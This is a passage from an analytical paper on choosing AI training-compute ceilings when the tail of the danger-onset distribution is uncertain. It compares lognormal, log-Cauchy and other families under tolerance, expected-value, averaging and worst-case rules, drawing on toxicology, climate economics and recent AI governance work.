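The planner extrapolates only from 10% to 1%, while a toxicologist may go from 10% to one in a million. In the methylcholanthrene data, the lognormal and log-logistic doses at 1% differ by a factor of only 1.3, but for the forecaster's wider curves, the 1% ceilings under the same two families differ by a factor of 3.6.

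But a toxicologist who cared only about a 1% risk wouldn't need to extrapolate. According to Mantel and Bryan, about 450 tumour-free mice are enough to show with high probability that the risk is below 1%. This works because the risk is a frequency, the share of mice that develop tumours. A planner couldn't test their 1% in the same way with 450 harmless training runs below the ceiling, because that 1% isn't a frequency and the runs would all share one onset.

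Biologists can also check an extrapolation after making it. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* (2015) used experiments that exposed 2,073 insect larvae to a bacterium. The researchers fitted two standard curves to only the doses that infected more than 20% of the larvae, picked the better fit, and compared its predictions with the results at lower doses. The predictions were systematically wrong because the standard curves assume that each bacterium acts independently, but these bacteria cooperated. Planners can't run the equivalent test for compute, because they would need data on hundreds of separate onsets of danger so that they could fit a curve to the higher ones and check it against the lowest.

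A planner also lacks the kind of record that Mantel and Bryan used. They had seen many slopes steeper than one, so they could call a slope of one shallow. Nobody has measured the spread of onsets across comparable AI capabilities, so a planner has no basis for calling any particular standard deviation cautious.

The estimates by Cotra and Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by modelling how AI works in more detail. Toxicologists have tried the same approach, with models that represent the biological steps between a dose and a tumour. *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* (2010) found that 20 years of effort had produced only a handful of models for low-dose risk, and that none had gained wide acceptance for that use. Many lacked data on one or more of the steps, so the modellers had to assume a curve for those steps, and that curve then determined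 the estimated risk at low doses.

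## Choosing a ceiling when the family is unknown

A planner must choose one ceiling even though several distributions fit the forecaster's three quantiles equally well and disagree about the lower tail. How much that disagreement matters depends on the rule she uses to set the ceiling. She can keep the risk within a fixed limit, weigh expected benefits against expected losses, average over the distributions, or guard against the worst of them.

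### Holding the risk to a fixed tolerance

Suppose the planner tolerates a 1% risk and uses the log-uniform. Her ceiling is 10^25.55 FLOP. If one of the other four curves is the right one, she has accepted a risk of 6% to 8% without knowing it. ("Right" here means describing what the evidence supports.)

Table 11 gives the error for every pair of families. Each row is a ceiling that meets the 1% tolerance under one family, and the columns give that ceiling's risk under each of the five. Where a ceiling is lower than necessary, the brackets give the compute forgone, in orders of magnitude.

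Table 11. Risk accepted by a 1% ceiling when another curve is right

| Curve used (ceiling) | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Log-Student-t | Log-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform (10^25.55) | 1% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Lognormal (10^24.4) | 0 (1.2) | 1% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Log-logistic (10^23.8) | 0 (1.7) | 0.4% (0.6) | 1% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Log-Student-t (10^22.5) | 0 (3.1) | 0.02% (1.9) | 0.2% (1.4) | 1% | 3.7% |
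| Log-Cauchy (10^7.3) | 0 (18.2) | about 0 (17.0) | about 0 (16.5) | 0.02% (15.1) | 1% |

If the planner rules out the log-Cauchy, switching from the lognormal ceiling to the log-Student-t ceiling lowers her highest possible risk from 2.9% to 1%. It also raises the most compute she might be giving up from 1.2 orders of magnitude to 3.1. She can't use a risk tolerance to judge whether that is a good trade, because a 1% tolerance gives no weight to a risk of 0.9% and rules out a risk of 1.1%, however valuable the extra compute is.

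### Weighing expected benefits against expected losses

Write b for the benefit of allowing one more order of magnitude of training compute, and L for the expected loss if danger-onset compute turns out to lie at or below the ceiling. L already allows for the chance that nobody builds the dangerous system, or that it does no harm. If both are constant, a ceiling of 10^x FLOP has a net value of

V(x) = b·x − L·F(x).

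Write f for the probability density, the slope of F. The derivative of V is b − L·f(x), which is zero when

f(x) = b/L.

For this to be a maximum, the second derivative, −L·f′(x), must be negative, so the density must be rising at x.

The density replaces the cumulative probability because the planner is deciding whether to allow slightly more compute. If she raises the ceiling by a small amount δ, she gains b·δ. The only new danger is that the onset lies between the old ceiling and the new one, which has probability f(x)·δ. If the onset is below the old ceiling, she was already exposed to it.

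The density equals b/L again on its falling side. For the lognormal with b/L = 0.01, this happens at about 10^32 FLOP. This is the worst nearby place to stop, because the planner has probably already passed the onset and going further would bring more benefit at little extra risk.

Table 12. Ceiling with the highest expected value, as an exponent of ten

| Family | b/L = 0.03 | b/L = 0.01 | b/L = 0.001 | Accepted risk at b/L = 0.01 |
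|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 24.8 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| Log-logistic | 24.8 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 0.9% |
| Log-Student-t (ν = 3) | 24.9 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 1.8% |
| Log-Cauchy | 25.5 | 23.5 | 13.6 | 4.6% |

The log-uniform's density jumps from 0 to 0.2 at its floor, so for any ratio below 0.2 the best ceiling is the floor itself.

At a ratio of 0.01, meaning that an order of magnitude of compute is worth 1% of the loss, the four smooth families give ceilings within about half an order of magnitude of each other, compared with a spread of 17 orders of magnitude under a 1% tolerance. This agreement is partly luck, because the density curves happen to cross near 10^24, where all four densities are close to 0.01. A heavy-tailed curve has less density than the lognormal just below the 10% quantile and more much further down. At a ratio of 0.001, the ceilings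 spread over nine orders of magnitude.

Even so, the family matters less here than under a tolerance of 0.1%. A tolerance ten times stricter puts the log-Cauchy's ceiling ten times as far below the median, but a ratio ten times stricter puts it only about 3.2 times as far below, because the log-Cauchy's density falls in proportion to 1/d², where d is the distance from the median.

The planner can also calculate how much she loses by assuming the wrong family. At a ratio of 0.01, she loses at most about 0.2% of L if she confuses one smooth family with another, and between 1.5% and 3.4% if she uses the log-uniform's floor when a smooth curve is right. At a ratio of 0.001, she loses 1.6% of L if she uses the lognormal's ceiling when the log-Cauchy is right, and 0.9% if she makes the opposite mistake. So the gap of nine orders of magnitude between those two ceilings matters less than its size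 suggests, provided that b and L are roughly right.

### Whether any ceiling is better than none

The condition f(x) = b/L finds the best ceiling in its neighbourhood. It doesn't show that a ceiling beats having none. If the largest run anybody could ever carry out is 10^M FLOP, abolishing a ceiling of 10^x gains b·(M − x) and adds L·(1 − F(x)) to the expected loss. The ceiling is better as long as

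M − x < (1 − F(x)) / (b/L).

At a ratio of 0.01, the right-hand side is at least 95 orders of magnitude for every family, and at 0.001 it is nearly 1,000. Even the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra associated with evolution is only 17 or 18 orders of magnitude above the smooth families' ceilings at a ratio of 0.01, so the ceiling is the better choice by a wide margin.

Under the lognormal, with 10^41 FLOP within reach, a ceiling is better than no ceiling only if each order of magnitude of compute is worth less than about 6% of the loss. Someone who values it at more than that should prefer no ceiling, even though the density condition still gives one near 10^25.4 FLOP.

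A catastrophe could also destroy the benefits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose profits grow with their technology until a disaster permanently ends those profits. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so disaster in effect strikes when the leading firm crosses an unknown threshold. If its rival's technology stays fixed, a firm should stop advancing once the proportional gain in profit from a small further advance no longer exceeds the hazard rate.

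A planner whose whole stake is W(x) faces the same problem. She maximises W(x)·(1 − F(x)), which gives

W′(x)/W(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

The right-hand side is the hazard rate, the density of the onset at x given that the onset is not below x. In the lower tail, 1 − F(x) is close to 1, so this condition is nearly the same as the one already derived, with W′/W in place of b/L.

The family matters again at high compute. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as technology advances. That holds for the lognormal and the log-logistic, but the hazards of the log-Cauchy and the log-Student-t fall in proportion to 1/d far above the median. Someone who assumes either of these last two distributions, and has scaled far past their median without trouble, should expect each further step to be safer than the last.

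### Where the ratio might come from

Under the density rule, a planner has to estimate a ratio instead of choosing a tolerance. Some work from 2026 helps with parts of that estimate.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies base their misuse thresholds on expected harm. For each kind of attack, the added harm is the number of attempts per year times the probability of success times the harm per success, minus the harm that would have happened without AI. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Under its central assumptions, a model able to carry out a whole network intrusion would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if its exposure were cut to about 1.5% of what public access allows. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year with public access.

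The 90% interval for the cybercrime estimate is $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the added harm between $13 billion and $133 billion. That whole range is above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access still holds, but the one about restricted access does not, because it depends on guesses about how well the restrictions work. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. Their lowest threshold for hacking is reached when models go from never completing a simulated intrusion to sometimes completing one, so it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

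A planner could use this kind of calculation to get a rough L for hacking, because there are victims to survey and losses to add up. Nobody has anything similar for losing control of a superintelligence, which most proposed ceilings are meant to prevent.

The ratio also depends on whose gains and losses count. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing labs with a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Under the common rule, the labs would keep slowing down until another month of delay reduced the cumulative hazard by only 0.0025. A competing lab stops slowing down when another month would still reduce it by 0.083, about 33 times as much, because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds and wants to reach the market first. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that the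 labs would race as fast as he assumed.

A planner who took her ratio from the labs' own behaviour might therefore set it about 30 times too high. In Table 12, increasing the ratio from 0.001 to 0.03 raises the ceiling by 2 orders of magnitude under the lognormal and by almost 12 under the log-Cauchy.

Some models use a hazard for each unit of capability gained instead of a probability distribution over compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab's progress from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost everything. It separates *state hazard*, the danger per month of having a model of a given capability, from *step hazard*, the danger per unit of capability gained in building a stronger one. Slowing down reduces step hazard only by giving safety research more time.

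Assuming how the hazard grows also means assuming a shape for the curve. Gan's scenario assumes that the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially, ninefold from start to finish, which puts three quarters of the danger in the second half. The overall 75% probability of catastrophe is a judgement he takes from the AI Futures Project. If capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and the hazard grew at the same rate at lower capabilities, the risk would fall by a constant factor with each order of magnitude less compute, as in the lower tail of a log-logistic distribution. A lognormal lower tail would require the hazard to grow by a smaller factor with each additional order of magnitude of compute.

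### Averaging over the families

A planner who can't choose a family can take a weighted average of them, as Cotra did with her hypotheses. The accepted risk is then at least the heaviest-tailed family's risk multiplied by its weight, because the other families' risks can't be negative.

At 10^24 FLOP the log-Cauchy's risk is 5.1%, so a 10% weight on it contributes 0.5 percentage points, as much as the lognormal's full, unweighted risk at that level. With the other 90% on the lognormal, the total risk is 0.98%. To keep the log-Cauchy's contribution at 10^24 below 0.1 percentage points, the planner would have to give it a weight of less than 2%.

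How much this moves the ceiling depends heavily on the rule she combines it with.

Table 13. Ceilings after averaging, as an exponent of ten

| Weights | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 0.1% | b/L = 0.01 | b/L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal only | 24.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| 90% lognormal, 10% log-Cauchy | 24.0 | 7.3 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| 20% on each of the five | 22.5 | no ceiling possible | 24.0 | 20.2 |

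At a tolerance of 0.1%, giving the log-Cauchy a 10% weight lowers the ceiling by 16 orders of magnitude. The lognormal has almost no probability that far down, so the ceiling falls to the point below which the log-Cauchy alone has 1% of its probability. Under the density rule with a ratio of 0.001, the same weight moves the ceiling by only 0.4 orders of magnitude. A curve that spreads a little probability over dozens of orders of magnitude has little effect under that rule, because very little of that probability lies near any one point.

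Averaging also helps by making the planner state how plausible she finds each tail. Using the lognormal alone gives the other four families zero weight, a strong opinion that few people would defend. But the weights are guesses, because the record of AI capabilities is too short to tell the families apart. A different list of families would also give a different average, even with equal weights.

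### Guarding against the worst case

The planner could avoid assigning weights by choosing a ceiling that meets her tolerance under every family she considers. With the five families and a 1% tolerance, that is the log-Cauchy's ceiling, 10^7.3 FLOP. If she considers every distribution that matches the three quantiles, no ceiling is low enough, because for any ceiling, some matching distribution puts the entire bottom 10% of the probability below it.

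Gan faces the same difficulty with a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. He asks when a regulator who doesn't know it can guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a delay of at most 12 months. In his scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety research is about 57 times the cap. At the productivity he fitted, reducing the hazard to the cap takes at least 17.2 months, even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. The regulator has 30 months, so she can guarantee both only if she can rule out productivity below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the fitted value. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, she couldn't guarantee any such cap.

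For compute, some limit on the lower tail has to do the same job. The planner has a few candidates:

- Admit no tail heavier than a log-Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The worst-case 1% ceiling is then 10^22.5.
- Keep the log-Cauchy but treat 10^22 FLOP as proven safe by past training runs. The worst case is then 10^23.3.
- Ask the forecaster for one more number. If she will say that the risk at 10^23 FLOP is at most 1%, then 10^23 is acceptable under every distribution consistent with her answers.

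The third seems the most honest because it depends entirely on a single judgement that other people can see and criticise, though this is also the judgement forecasters are least able to make well.

Economists have found rules with good worst-case guarantees, but they consider a different worst case. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator and a firm that are both unsure whether a technology is harmful. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. The paper proves that the best guarantee comes from a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator sets the cap where she would stop if she controlled the technology herself, and revises it as she learns more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

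In the speed-limit model, the regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is harmful. The guarantee holds whatever the firm learns or wants, but it doesn't cover an error in that starting probability. A compute planner would still need F to calculate the first cap. The result does support revising the ceiling as evidence comes in, which most draft agreements already allow.

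Combining the worst case with expected value gives less extreme ceilings. Of the five families, the log-Cauchy has the highest risk below 10^26, so a planner who maximises her worst-case expected value gets the log-Cauchy ceilings from Table 12, which are 10^23.5 at a ratio of 0.01 and 10^13.6 at 0.001. If she instead allows every distribution that matches the quantiles, the worst case for any ceiling below 10^26 is that the full 10% lies beneath it. Lowering the ceiling then gives up benefits without reducing the worst-case risk, so her ceiling is 10^26 unless she prefers to ban training altogether. This is an odd result, because 10^26 is 100 times MIRI's ceiling, yet allowing every matching distribution permits no training under a risk tolerance.

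### The dispute over precaution

MIRI's foggy cliff analogy is a version of an older argument that not knowing the shape of the distribution's tail is itself a reason for caution. Economists debated this argument in the context of climate change around 2010.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, looked at how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He fitted a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two judgements, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The probability of at least 6°C was 2% under the normal and 6% under the Pareto. For 10°C it was less than one in a million under the normal and 1.4% under the Pareto, a factor of 20,000. Nobody has observed enough extreme cases to tell which distribution is right. Weitzman saw cutting emissions mainly as insurance against the extremes,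 and thought that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalued it.

Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", if uncertainty about a distribution's parameters makes the tail fat and the possible loss has no effective limit, the expected loss is infinite and society should pay almost anything to reduce it. Nordhaus points out that this result requires strong risk aversion as well as fat tails.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, criticized the assumption that losses have no upper limit. He compared a thin-tailed exponential with a fat-tailed Pareto, each giving about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, and measured the benefit of preventing warming by how much an extra unit of consumption would be worth in a world damaged by it. Without a limit on that value, its expectation was 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. With a limit, the expectation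 can be higher under the exponential. If the value stops rising at 5°C, his formulas give about 10.4 for the exponential and 7.9 for the Pareto. If it keeps rising beyond about 10°C, the expectation is again higher under the Pareto.

Pindyck's objection applies quite well to compute. In the density rule the loss is L however far below the ceiling the onset lies, so the expected loss stays finite. A heavy tail can also lead to a higher ceiling. At b/L = 0.03 the ceiling is 10^25.5 FLOP under the log-Cauchy but only 10^24.8 under the lognormal, because the log-Cauchy puts less probability just below 10^26.

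Weitzman's side can fairly reply that the answer then depends on the limit on losses, which the data can't supply either. Someone who counts all future generations might value a tenfold increase in compute at a millionth of the loss. The lower tail would still matter just as much to her. Her ceiling would be 10^20.2 FLOP under the lognormal and 10^15.3 under the log-logistic, and under the log-Student-t she couldn't allow a single operation.

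A different objection is that caution is expensive. MIRI accepts that a ceiling set too low would forgo a great deal, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives this much more weight. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 after a success, then launching with a probability p of killing everyone raises their life expectancy when

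(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when p is below about 97%.

This p is the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone once somebody launches it, not the accepted risk F, so it doesn't justify a ceiling with F at 97%. The 97% also comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually between zero and several years, and longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. His argument therefore counts more against keeping a ceiling for decades, as MIRI's agreement might, than against a low ceiling for a few years.

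Critics most often attack the premise that only people now alive count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong version, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this perspective is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The 97% figure therefore illustrates how much depends on whose lives count, and a planner shouldn't use it as a risk tolerance.

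Some people accept more than 1% even under less extreme assumptions. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it called any such estimate very speculative. F can also be larger than the chance of catastrophe a planner tolerates. If there is a one in five chance of catastrophe when the onset lies below the ceiling, a planner who tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe can accept F = 5%. At that level, the choice of family hardly matters unless the log-Cauchy is among the candidates.

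Pindyck adds that a society can spend only so much on precaution. A society willing to give up 10% of its income to avert any one of 12 catastrophes can't give up 120% to avert them all. A ceiling on compute competes for that limited income with measures against pandemics and nuclear war, some of which might benefit from more capable AI.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distrust probability estimates of AI risk. Engineers can quantify risk in aviation because they have historical data and know how aircraft fail, but they think AI may fail in fundamentally unpredictable ways. They therefore use compute as a practical stand-in for risk. They propose that an expert panel revise the compute limit as algorithms improve, using tests of what models can do and leaving a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

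A planner who works this way avoids false precision and can start before anyone agrees on a distribution, but her choice of margin still implies a view of the tail, even if she never writes down a probability. If the panel's best estimate were 10^26 FLOP and the panel set the ceiling one order of magnitude lower, the forecaster's risk would fall from 10% to 2.7% under the lognormal but only to 6.8% under the log-Cauchy. Reducing the risk to 1% would require a margin of 1.6 orders of magnitude under the lognormal and 3.5 under the log-Student-t.
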